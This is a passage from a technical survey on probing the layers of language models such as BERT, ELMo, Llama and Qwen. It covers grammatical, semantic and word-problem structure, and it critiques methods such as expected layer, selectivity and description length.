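| 9 | 80.1 | 47.9 | 83.1 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 63.4 |
| 12 | 69.5 | 49.1 | 76.5 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 65.2 |

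The word-content probe must identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. Top constituents are the sentence's main phrases in order, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The word-order probe detects whether two neighbouring words have changed places, and the odd-word probe detects whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb. The other three properties are the depth of the syntax tree, whether the object is singular or plural, and whether two joined clauses have changed places.

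Jawahar and colleagues classify sentence length and word content as surface properties. They classify tree depth, top constituents and word order as syntactic, and the remaining five properties as semantic. They conclude from the probing scores that BERT encodes surface information in its bottom layers, syntax in its middle layers and semantics in its top layers.

The surface properties fit this description. Sentence length peaks at layer 3 and word content at layer 4, and both are much harder to decode by layer 12. The syntactic and semantic properties overlap. Subject number, classified as semantic, peaks at layer 6, before top constituents at layer 7 and word order at layer 9. Tense also peaks at layer 9, but its score varies by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11. Only the odd-word score peaks in the last layer, where it reaches just 65.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

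The score for word content is low at layer 1 because the probe reads the [CLS] vector. That vector starts out the same for every sentence, and layer 1 gives it one weighted sum per attention head over all the tokens, so each word contributes only a little. The words are still easy to identify from their own vectors. The rise from 24.9% to 69.8% therefore reflects information moving into [CLS] that was already in the other tokens' vectors. A probe on the average of all the token vectors would probably start much higher.

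Comparing BERT with its untrained copy helps separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. The untrained copy's accuracy on word content is about 0.1%, no better than guessing, so the identifiable word information in [CLS] comes from training. But it scores about 91% on sentence length at layer 12, 21 points above the trained model. Its attention is probably spread almost evenly over the tokens, which would leave [CLS] with a rough average of the position vectors, an average that depends on sentence length. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training replaces such simple information with more complex information.

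Subtracting the untrained baseline can also change which layer looks best. Probes for object number are most accurate at layer 7 (82.2%), but their largest gain over the untrained network is at layer 1, where they score 76.7%, compared with 50.4% on the untrained network. The gain measures how much training has improved a probe's ability to decode the property at that layer.

### Phrases, agreement and syntax trees

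Jawahar and colleagues also tested whether BERT's vectors group phrases by type. They took 3,000 labelled phrases, such as the verb phrase "to demonstrate", and 500 stretches of text that were not phrases. They represented each by the hidden states of its first and last tokens and the product and difference of those states. They sorted these vectors into ten clusters and used normalised mutual information to measure how well the clusters matched the phrase types. The score was 0.38 at layer 1, 0.24 at layer 5 and 0.19 at layer 12.

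The clustering result, that lower layers capture phrases better, seems to conflict with the probing result for top constituents, which peaks at layer 7. However, clustering, unlike probing, depends on the distances between vectors, and the two tests also measure different things. The first word often indicates a phrase's type, as "to" does in "to demonstrate", so vectors that mostly reflect the words themselves could produce good clusters. Identifying top constituents requires finding a sentence's main phrases in order, which can't be done from one word.

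Subject-verb agreement separates wording from grammar more directly. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although the singular noun "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call such a noun an attractor. Jawahar and colleagues masked the verb and trained a probe to predict whether it was singular or plural from the hidden state at that position.

| Layer | No attractor | One attractor | Two attractors | Four attractors |
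|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 94.4 | 53.0 | 33.0 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 48.9 |
| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.4 |

With four attractors, the probe at layer 1 is right only 20% of the time, well below 50%, which suggests that it follows the nearby nouns instead of the subject. The subject has more influence in the middle and upper layers, and the best layer is 8 or 9 regardless of the number of attractors. Without attractors, the scores vary by less than five points across all 12 layers, so this change barely shows. A probe for problem structure also needs to be tested on cases where the words suggest the wrong answer.

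Jawahar and colleagues tested which kind of word arrangement best describes BERT's sentence vectors. They trained a simple network to approximate each layer's [CLS] vector by combining word vectors with roles, such as a word's position counted from the left or its place in the syntax tree. Tree roles gave a smaller error than all the alternatives from layer 5 upwards. At layer 7, the mean squared error was 0.018 with tree roles, 0.020 with left-to-right positions and 0.024 with random trees. In layers 1 to 4, left-to-right positions did as well as tree roles or slightly better.

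### Mixing weights and expected layers

A probe on a single layer can miss information that is spread over several layers or that a later layer has discarded. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, therefore let each probe draw on many layers at once. They tested the 24-layer BERT-large on eight tasks, including identifying parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe could use only the hidden states of the words being labeled, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

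For each task, the probe learns one weight per layer and mixes a token's hidden states into a single vector:

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ)

Here h_i^(ℓ) is the hidden state of token i at layer ℓ, the weights s_ℓ add up to one, and γ is a learned scale. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

Σ_ℓ ℓ · s_ℓ

Tenney and colleagues' other measure uses a series of probes. The first has access only to layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to all 25. The gain from layer ℓ is

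Δ_ℓ = Score_ℓ - Score_(ℓ-1)

and the expected layer is the average of the layer numbers weighted by these gains:

Σ_(ℓ≥1) ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_(ℓ≥1) Δ_ℓ

Suppose a four-layer model scores 60, 70, 80, 84 and 84 at layers 0 to 4. The gains are 10, 10, 4 and 0, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 4 + 4 × 0) / 24 = 42/24, or 1.75. The formula leaves out the 60 points from word embeddings alone and the 16 points still missing at layer 4. It also gives odd results when a score falls. If the last score were 82 instead of 84, the expected layer would drop to 34/22, or about 1.55, even though the scores at layers 1 to 3 were the same.

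The two measures can differ for the same task because the expected layer depends on where examples first become solvable, whereas the centre of gravity depends on how the probe weights the layers when it has access to all of them. If the full probe's weights in this example were 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the centre of gravity would be 2.6.

In BERT-large, most of the gains for many tasks come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to simple statistics, which are enough to guess many labels. At layer 0, for instance, 89% of the part-of-speech tags are already correct. The later layers matter more for the difficult cases.

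Tenney and colleagues nevertheless report the same order on both measures: parts of speech first, then phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Older language-processing software ran its components in roughly this order. BERT-base shows the same order at similar relative depths. For two of the semantic tasks, the weights were spread almost evenly over all the layers, so neither task could be clearly assigned to particular layers.

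Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then favoured the label of organisation (here, a sports team) after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues warn that such results do not show how BERT uses the information.

### Doubts about the order of layers

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested both sets of results statistically. They numbered Jawahar and colleagues' surface tasks 1, syntactic tasks 2 and semantic tasks 3, then used Kendall's τ to compare these numbers with each task's best layer. Kendall's τ is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one reverses the other.

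τ was 0.596 with all ten tasks and fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. When Niu and colleagues gave every task a different layer and chose the assignment with the highest combined accuracy, τ was 0.455 with all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks. The scores separate surface tasks from the rest but provide little evidence that syntax comes before semantics. With only eight tasks, however, the analysis could easily miss a moderate relationship. The task labels are also debatable, as Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and number may belong to grammar.

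For Tenney and colleagues' tasks, the centre of gravity correlated only weakly with the expected order (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), but the expected layer correlated very strongly with it (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005). Niu and colleagues object to the expected layer because layer numbers are ordinal, which means they give an order but no distances. The step from layer 2 to layer 3 may involve much more processing than the step from 12 to 13, so an average such as 1.75 has no clear meaning.

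The expected layer also combines the depth of a task's gains with their spread across layers. If a task gained equally from all 24 layers of BERT-large, its expected layer would be 12.5. A task that gained equally from only layers 1 to 4 would have an expected layer of 2.5. The first task would look much deeper, although both started to improve at layer 1. In Tenney and colleagues' results, the largest single gain for every task comes in the first four layers, and for six of the eight it comes in layer 1. The concentration of the gains predicts the order of the tasks almost as well as the expected layer does (r = -0.869).

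Niu and colleagues also tried a measure that uses only the ranking of the gains and still found the order (r = -0.793). They conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is inconclusive. The same data would also fit a model in which all three kinds of information run in parallel through the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

Their own probe, GridLoc, learns attention weights for both layers and tokens, and these weights can differ for each sentence. They trained it on the ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded the results after each of 30 training epochs. The correlation with the surface-syntax-semantics order was 0.503, but it fell to 0.134 without the surface tasks. The preferred layer varied a lot from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers for tense.

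The preferred token was much more stable. The word-content probe gave most weight to the word it had to find, the tense probe to the verb and the sentence-length probe to [CLS]. This supports the explanation that word content scored low at layer 1 because [CLS] is the wrong place to look for a single word. The tree-depth probe was the exception, with weight on prepositions at an average layer of about 3 and on nouns at about 7.

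Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, studied BERT's layers without starting from a list of tasks. They used principal components, the directions in which a layer's sentence vectors vary most, and looked for inputs that produced particular activation patterns along them. Even in the higher layers, most of these patterns reflected a mixture of low-level features, many related to sentence complexity. Nikolaev and Padó suggest that these features come from BERT's pretraining tasks.

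This means that "semantic information at the top" poorly describes what most distinguishes one sentence vector from another in BERT's upper layers. It does not contradict the probing results, because a probe can use directions along which the vectors vary very little.

### Control tasks

A probe may predict a label correctly by first recognising the word. "Apples" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify "apples" and remember its label does not need any further grammatical information from the hidden state. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created control tasks in which each word has a random label. "Apples" might count as a verb, and would keep this label wherever it occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with such a task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They define selectivity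 as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2% accuracy, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's 0.1-point advantage on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points.

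Selectivity also reversed the order of ELMo's two contextual layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was more accurate on layer 1 (97.2%) than on layer 2 (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on layer 1 (26.0 against 31.4). The random labels were harder to learn from layer 2, which suggests that the words were harder to identify there. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that layer 1 may have the higher accuracy because the probe can use word identity more easily, not because the layer represents parts of speech better. The order did not reverse for grammatical dependencies, where their simplest probe had higher accuracy and higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2) on layer 1.

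Subtracting the control accuracy is a rough correction, because it does not show how much the probe relied on word identity in the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to the design of the control task, which always gives a word the same label. The best possible model for that task just memorises words, but memorising words is not enough in real language tasks, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

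*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method gets labels from the language model through a learned prompt instead of an added classifier. It reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared. Other experiments in the same study pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the false assumption that a model's representations contain nothing useful for a random task. The representations contain each word's identity, which is all the task requires.

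The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a standard baseline, and researchers now adapt them to check for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than the second control, with AUROC higher by an average of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

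### Description length

Layer 0 already contains the whole text, so comparing layers means comparing how easily a probe can learn a property from each one. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because two probes can reach the same final accuracy even if one needed 100 examples and the other 100,000.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure ease of learning in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes -log₂ p bits, so the message is shorter when the probe is confident and correct.

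Bob also needs the probe, and its cost has to count. In the online version, Alice sends the first block of labels without any probe. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t_1, t_2, up to t_S, the total length is

L = t_1 log₂ K - Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels from t_i + 1 to t_(i+1))

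where p_i is the probability under the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

For example, suppose the tense labels for 16 sentences, each with two possible values, are sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. The first block takes 4 bits. On one layer, the probe gives the correct tense a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third. These blocks need about 0.6 bits each, for a total of 5.2 bits. On another layer, the probe gives each tense a probability of 0.5 in the second block but reaches the same 0.95 in the third, for a total of 8.6 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but tense is easier to learn from the first layer.

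The other version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. A probe that learns a simple rule needs only a few precise weights, so it takes fewer bits to send than one that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels. The two versions gave similar results.

On ELMo's layer 0, a standard MLP was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the variational code was much shorter for the real labels (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267 kilobits), so description length distinguished the real task from the random one even where accuracy ranked them incorrectly.

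Together with Hewitt and Liang's results, these experiments give three different answers about part of speech in the same two ELMo layers.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Accuracy, MLP, random seed 0 | 97.38% | 97.48% | 2 |
| Accuracy, MLP, random seed 1 | 97.48% | 97.31% | 1 |
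| Description length (variational) | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | 1 |

With the MLP, which layer scores highest on accuracy can depend on the probe's starting weights. Layer 1 is clearly better on description length, since part of speech is easier to learn there by any means, including word recognition. Layer 2 is better on selectivity, which is lower for layers where words are easy to recognise. Selectivity is more relevant to separating structure from wording, but only if word identity is the main shortcut.

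Voita and Titov found a similar reversal when they probed ELMo for the relation between two expressions in a sentence, such as an instrument and its user. Layer 2 had the higher accuracy (77.0% against 75.2%), but layer 1 had the shorter variational code (8.0 kilobits against 8.4). These ELMo numbers don't apply to BERT's 12 layers, but they show that a gap of one or two points between layers, like many in Jawahar and colleagues' table, is too small to decide which layer represents a property best.

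### Words and inflection in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models in six languages, from BERT-base to decoder-only models with about 8 billion parameters. Its design resembles the four word problems on a smaller scale. "Walk" and "walked" share a lexeme, or dictionary word, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection, the past tense. For each word, the probes used the hidden state of the word's last token instead of the hidden state of [CLS].

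The table gives the results of their linear probes in English at five relative depths.

| Model and measure | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, lexeme accuracy | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| BERT-base, inflection accuracy | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.951 |
| BERT-base, inflection selectivity | 0.348 | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.609 |
| Llama 3 8B, lexeme accuracy | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
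| Llama 3 8B, inflection accuracy | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.962 |
| Llama 3 8B, inflection selectivity | 0.041 | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.474 | 0.497 |

In BERT, the lexeme is easiest to decode at the start and gets steadily harder to decode in later layers, whereas Jawahar and colleagues' word-content scores rise at first. Llama's last layer retains much more of this information than BERT's. In several other decoder-only models, lexeme accuracy dips in the middle layers and then partly recovers, much as Rizwan and colleagues found with their probes for token identity. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, it falls from 0.944 to 0.694 at 50% depth, then rises to 0.792 at 75%.

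Which layer looks best again depends on the score. BERT's inflection accuracy is highest in the middle of the network, but its selectivity is highest in the last layer. Accuracy hardly changes between these two points, while the control score drops from 0.42 to 0.34. Most of the rise in selectivity therefore comes from a loss of information about word identity.

Selectivity for the lexeme stays low in every model, between about 0.09 and 0.13 in BERT-base. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. But the control task assigns a random label to each word form, and identifying a lexeme is almost the same task as identifying a word form, so the difference between the lexeme and control scores was bound to be small. Comparing lexeme with inflection is also a problem, because there are far more lexemes than inflections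 and rare lexemes account for most errors. Li and Subramani acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap.

Inflection also stays easy to decode in layers where other factors dominate the distances between representations. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a few dimensions reach values of about 8,000, and one or two directions account for most of the variance, but a linear probe halfway through the model still identifies inflection with 95.9% accuracy.

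Li and Subramani tracked two of the models, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, during pretraining. Inflection was already easy to decode at the earliest checkpoints. Lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and then tended to fall. Training also made sentence length, another surface property, harder to recover from BERT.

### Smaller and larger pieces of a sentence

*Derivational Probing* (2025) calculates the expected layer for parts of a syntax tree in BERT. Its probe transforms the hidden states so that the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the tree. An algorithm then reconstructs the tree from these distances. The study scores small parts, such as the subject phrase, separately from the links between the main verb and its direct dependents.

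In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links within small phrases had a lower expected layer than links around the main verb. In "The concert caused a major stir", the links within "a major stir" would typically become recoverable before the link between "caused" and "stir". This finding is more specific than a claim about syntax as a whole, because all the scores concern the same kind of link in the same sentences. However, the objection that an expected layer confuses late gains with widely spread gains also applies here, and the study used only single-clause sentences.

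*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews 337 studies of syntax in transformer models published up to July 2025. Of the 56 probing studies that reported where syntax was easiest to decode, most found it was in the middle layers. They typically described syntax as stronger there, without claiming it was absent elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues also note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places.

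Of 147 probing studies, 85% recovered syntactic information. According to the review, this figure may partly reflect a preference for publishing positive results. The evidence is also narrow, because 69% of all the articles cover only English, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of the individual results. Probing has become less common since 2022, possibly because researchers are more aware of its limits.

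The review itself shows one of those limits. When researchers test models' output, the models do clearly better on some parts of syntax, such as agreement, than on others, such as negation, but probes succeed about equally often on all of them. A successful probe is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles a construction.

### Surface and abstract properties in Llama 3.1

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, compared four sentence properties (language, tense, subjectivity and truthfulness) in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their linear probe predicts the model's own answer rather than the correct one. They first ask the model, for example, whether a sentence is true, and record the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The probe then predicts these probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence's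 last token, without access to the question.

The probe could predict Llama's answers about language and tense from the early layers. For subjectivity and truthfulness, its score rose with depth and peaked in the middle layers. Gemma showed a similar pattern except for subjectivity, where it gave nearly the same answer to every sentence, so the probe had little to predict. Valer and colleagues conclude that surface features appear in the early layers and more abstract ones peak in the middle.

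For subjectivity, the probe reproduced Llama's answers fairly well halfway up the model, with an F1 score of 0.88 (F1 combines the rates of missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect). But Llama's answers scored only 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the 0.64 for always choosing the more common label. The probe therefore finds Llama's often mistaken judgement in the middle layers, not a reliable representation of subjectivity.

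The four properties also come from different sets of sentences and have between two and twenty possible answers, so some of the differences between layers may reflect task difficulty. Researchers disagree about which properties are surface and which are abstract. Valer and colleagues treat tense as a surface property that appears early, whereas Jawahar and colleagues classified it as semantic and used it as evidence that the top layers encode meaning. Truthfulness is more abstract than tense, but it is not a structure that two differently worded texts can share, the way A and C share a subtraction.

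## Probing layers for the structure of a problem

Researchers have also trained probes to predict a word problem's equation or the relations among its quantities. The results are harder to interpret than those for grammar, because a problem's wording often reveals its structure. "Every" suggests multiplication and "left" suggests subtraction, so a probe can predict many equations from a layer that encodes only vocabulary.

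### Right answers without the question

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, measured how much of a problem a solver needs. They trained three solvers on two collections of elementary-school problems, MAWPS and ASDiv-A, then deleted the question from every test problem. For Problem A, this would leave only "Mia has 12 apples and eats 5." The best solver, Graph2Tree, still got most of the answers right. A solver they built to ignore word order did equally well on MAWPS. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the score for always using the most common equation template.

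| Collection | Graph2Tree, whole problem | Graph2Tree, no question | Solver without word order | Most common template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 88.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 17.7 |
| ASDiv-A | 82.2 | 64.4 | 51.2 | 21.2 |
| SVAMP | 43.8 | 30.8 | 18.3 | 11.7 |

The solver without word order usually relied on a single word. In a problem where John delivered 3 letters "at every house" to 8 houses, the solver correctly wrote 3 × 8. When the problem instead gave a total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, the solver still attended to "every" and wrote 3 × 24.

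Patel and colleagues built SVAMP to make such shortcuts less useful. They created 1,000 new problems by varying the question, the events or the order of the information in 100 problems from ASDiv-A. In one pair, Allan brings two balloons to the park and Jake brings four, and the question changes from how many they have together to how many more Jake has than Allan. Solvers trained on MAWPS and ASDiv-A did much worse on the new problems, so a good part of their earlier success must have come from familiar wording.

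A probe that predicts the equations of MAWPS problems with 75% accuracy may therefore have detected only their wording. Sundaram and colleagues point to the same weakness in the data. BERT improved word-problem solvers less than it improved other language systems, and they suggest this was because the datasets were too small or their vocabulary too repetitive.

Strohmaier and colleagues found that newer models solve standard word problems almost perfectly, but these models are still sensitive to how a problem is presented. When Nath and colleagues changed only the numbers in some of their stories, models failed problems they had solved in the original version. Asking the models for a Python program instead of a direct answer did not consistently reduce the differences between problems written as stories, as symbols and as equations in words.

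Some of these failures may be arithmetic errors. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models for either a problem's answer or just the expression that gives it, such as 12 × (50/60). The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps. Without written reasoning, the models were better at setting up expressions than at calculating them. Written reasoning raised accuracy on answers by an average of 62.8 percentage points, but by only 6.7 points on expressions with letters in place of numbers. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to represent a problem's structure.

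### Probes on story analogies

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used probes to find the layers in which a model separates shared structure from shared words. They took 360 items from the StoryAnalogy collection, each with a source story, an analogous target story, and a distractor with similar nouns. In one analogous pair, someone misses a train but meets a dear friend, and someone else gets injured but comes back stronger.

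The researchers paired each source story with its target and with its distractor, making 720 pairs, and ran them through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each. For every head, they recorded the output at the last token and trained a linear probe to distinguish the analogous pairs from the others. They used five-fold cross-validation to test each probe on pairs it had not trained on.

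The probes began to beat guessing, which would be 50% accurate, in the early to middle layers. Their accuracy then rose markedly, averaging 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model builds up a representation of analogical structure, which becomes linearly separable from lexical similarity in the middle layers. Gemma 2 9B also did best in the middle layers, and Llama 2 13B did best slightly earlier.

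The models did worse when Lee and colleagues asked them to choose the analogous story. An item counted as correct only if the model chose the target in both orders of presentation, which would happen 25% of the time with random guessing. Qwen got 197 of the 360 items right (55%), Gemma 219 (61%) and Llama 150 (42%).

### Shared nouns as a shortcut

Because of how the items were built, the probes could find the right label much more easily than by comparing the stories' relations. The distractors have nouns similar to the source's, while the targets share very few characters or objects with it, so a probe could label a pair as analogous whenever the two stories share few nouns.

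The same difficulty arises with the four word problems. With A as the source, C is the target and B is the distractor. A and B both mention Mia and apples, whereas A and C have no such overlap. A probe trained to separate A–C from A–B could therefore succeed by detecting repeated nouns. Testing it on A–D would reveal this, because the probe would classify the pair as analogous even though D shares neither A's nouns nor its structure.

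Lee and colleagues could have run this test on the two randomly chosen stories that StoryAnalogy originally included as further wrong answers for each item, but they removed these stories to concentrate on the distractors. If the trained probes had labelled the random stories as analogous, this would have been strong evidence that the probes were detecting nouns. A classifier given only the number of nouns two stories share would be another useful baseline. The paper reports neither test and gives no results for layer 0 or an untrained model.

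The rise in accuracy with depth does not rule out the shortcut. A probe on the last token performs at chance at layer 0, because information about shared nouns and shared relations reaches that token only through attention. Accuracy would therefore rise over the first layers whether the probe detected shared nouns or shared relations.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed the last input token of Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means inferring the best explanation for some observations). Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32 of 40. But each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, and the datasets differ in vocabulary, style and number of answer options, so a probe could get every label right by recognising the dataset.

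Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove from the hidden states whatever could be predicted from the dataset, the number of options and the response length. Accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but their test cannot show this. The dataset labels and reasoning labels match one to one, so removing one necessarily removes the other. The experiment shows that the two explanations are confounded. Separating them would require deductive and inductive problems in the same format.

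### Matching tokens between two stories

Lee and colleagues' other measure is less vulnerable to shared nouns. Their mutual alignment score counts how many tokens in two stories are each other's closest match. For a source story with m tokens and a candidate story with n tokens, it works as follows:

1. Scale all the token vectors from one layer to length 1 and calculate the cosine similarity of every source token with every candidate token.
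2. For each source token, find the most similar candidate token.
3. For that candidate token, find the most similar source token. If this is the token from step 2, count a match.
4. Divide the number of matches by m or n, whichever is smaller.

Here are invented similarities for three words from Problem A and three from Problem C.

| | litres | loses | remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
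| eats | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| left | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

"Apples" and "litres" are each other's best match, and so are "left" and "loses". "Eats" is closest to "loses", but "loses" is closer to "left", so "eats" has no match. The score is 2/3. It includes the match between "left" and "loses", although "left" corresponds to "remain" and "eats" to "loses", because it measures how many tokens pair up, whether or not the pairs are correct.

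When Qwen answered an item correctly, the source consistently scored higher with the target than with the distractor, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. When it answered incorrectly, the distractor scored higher in most layers. In one analogy, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

Shared nouns should raise the distractor's score, since a word is usually very similar to another occurrence of itself, so they cannot explain why the target scored higher in the correct items. Nor can a shared component that adds equally to both scores. But the score also counts matching function words and punctuation, so a target that resembles the source in sentence form can score well without sharing its relations. The result is also a correlation, because the items were grouped by the model's answers. The model may do better on items whose target is easy to match.

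### Relations in word analogies

Lee and colleagues studied relations more directly with word analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which a model should complete with "George Orwell". They used Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5-14B. For each model, they kept only analogies whose facts it could recall when prompted for them separately. They also removed any that it could complete without "Jane Austen" or without the whole first pair, because these did not require an analogy. From the rest, they drew 500 that the model completed correctly and 500 that it did not.

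They first blocked the final token's attention to one part of the text at a time, in windows covering a fifth of the layers. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle to upper layers often changed the output, and "Jane Austen" had its effect in slightly earlier layers. In the incorrect cases, blocking the linking word "as" in the early to middle layers also had a strong effect.

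They used a method called Patchscopes to find out what these tokens encode, copying hidden states into a second prompt designed to make the model describe them. The prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with an unfinished pair. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They could recover facts about the individual entities up to the middle and upper layers whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation was much harder to recover when the model had answered incorrectly.

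This reading of the relation is uncertain because the second prompt in the "Jane Austen" test contained the word "Persuasion". The model might have worked out "author of" from the book and the facts about its author, even if the copied state did not contain the relation. This would less clearly explain the difference between correct and incorrect cases, unless the incorrect ones involved relations that are harder to name.

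In another experiment, the researchers took analogies about authors, composers and official languages that the model got wrong, and replaced the first pair in each with a pair from an analogy it got right. If the model still failed, they copied the hidden state of the second entity ("Jane Austen" in the example) into the position of "as".

| Model | Corrected in total | Corrected by a new first pair | Corrected by copying, out of the remaining cases |
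|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 61.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.3% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.8% | 32.3% | 25.9% |

Copying worked best from layers up to the middle of the network into early layers at the word "as". Lee and colleagues infer that models often encode a relation but fail to apply it to the new entity. The copying results are probably too favourable, because they come from whichever combination of source and destination layers worked best, out of 2,304 in Qwen. Copying an unrelated vector might also correct some answers by disturbing the faulty computation, but Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison.

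### Dependencies among quantities in a synthetic world

Another way to keep words from predicting structure is to generate the problems automatically. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that draws a random set of quantities, randomly decides which depend on which, and describes each dependency in a sentence. A typical sentence says that the number of film studios at Central High equals the number of school daypacks in each dance studio plus the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio. Quantities with the same names can have different dependencies in another problem.

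They trained a 12-layer model similar to GPT-2 from scratch on such problems and their solutions. All calculations used remainders after division by 23, which kept the numbers small. The test problems had solution templates that never occurred in training, and the model solved about 99% of the test problems of ordinary length.

Ye and colleagues then froze the model and probed it for several relations. One probe predicts whether quantity A depends on quantity B, directly or through other quantities. In their example, the number of school daypacks in each film studio depends on the number in each dance studio. No sentence mentions both quantities, but they are connected through the number of film studios at Central High. Another probe predicts whether a quantity is needed to answer the question.

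An ordinary linear probe has no way to specify which two quantities it is testing. Ye and colleagues therefore cut off the text at the point of interest, added the names of the quantities between two special markers, and put a linear classifier on the final layer's hidden state at the closing marker. They also trained a small rank-8 adjustment to the input embeddings so the frozen model could handle the new format.

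Always answering "no" would be right for 83% of the dependency questions, so accuracy was reported separately for dependent and independent pairs. It was about 98% or higher for both. The same method did much worse on a randomly initialised model, so the classifier and the small adjustment could not have solved the task by themselves. The probe was also accurate for quantities that the question did not require, even though the training solutions never calculated them.

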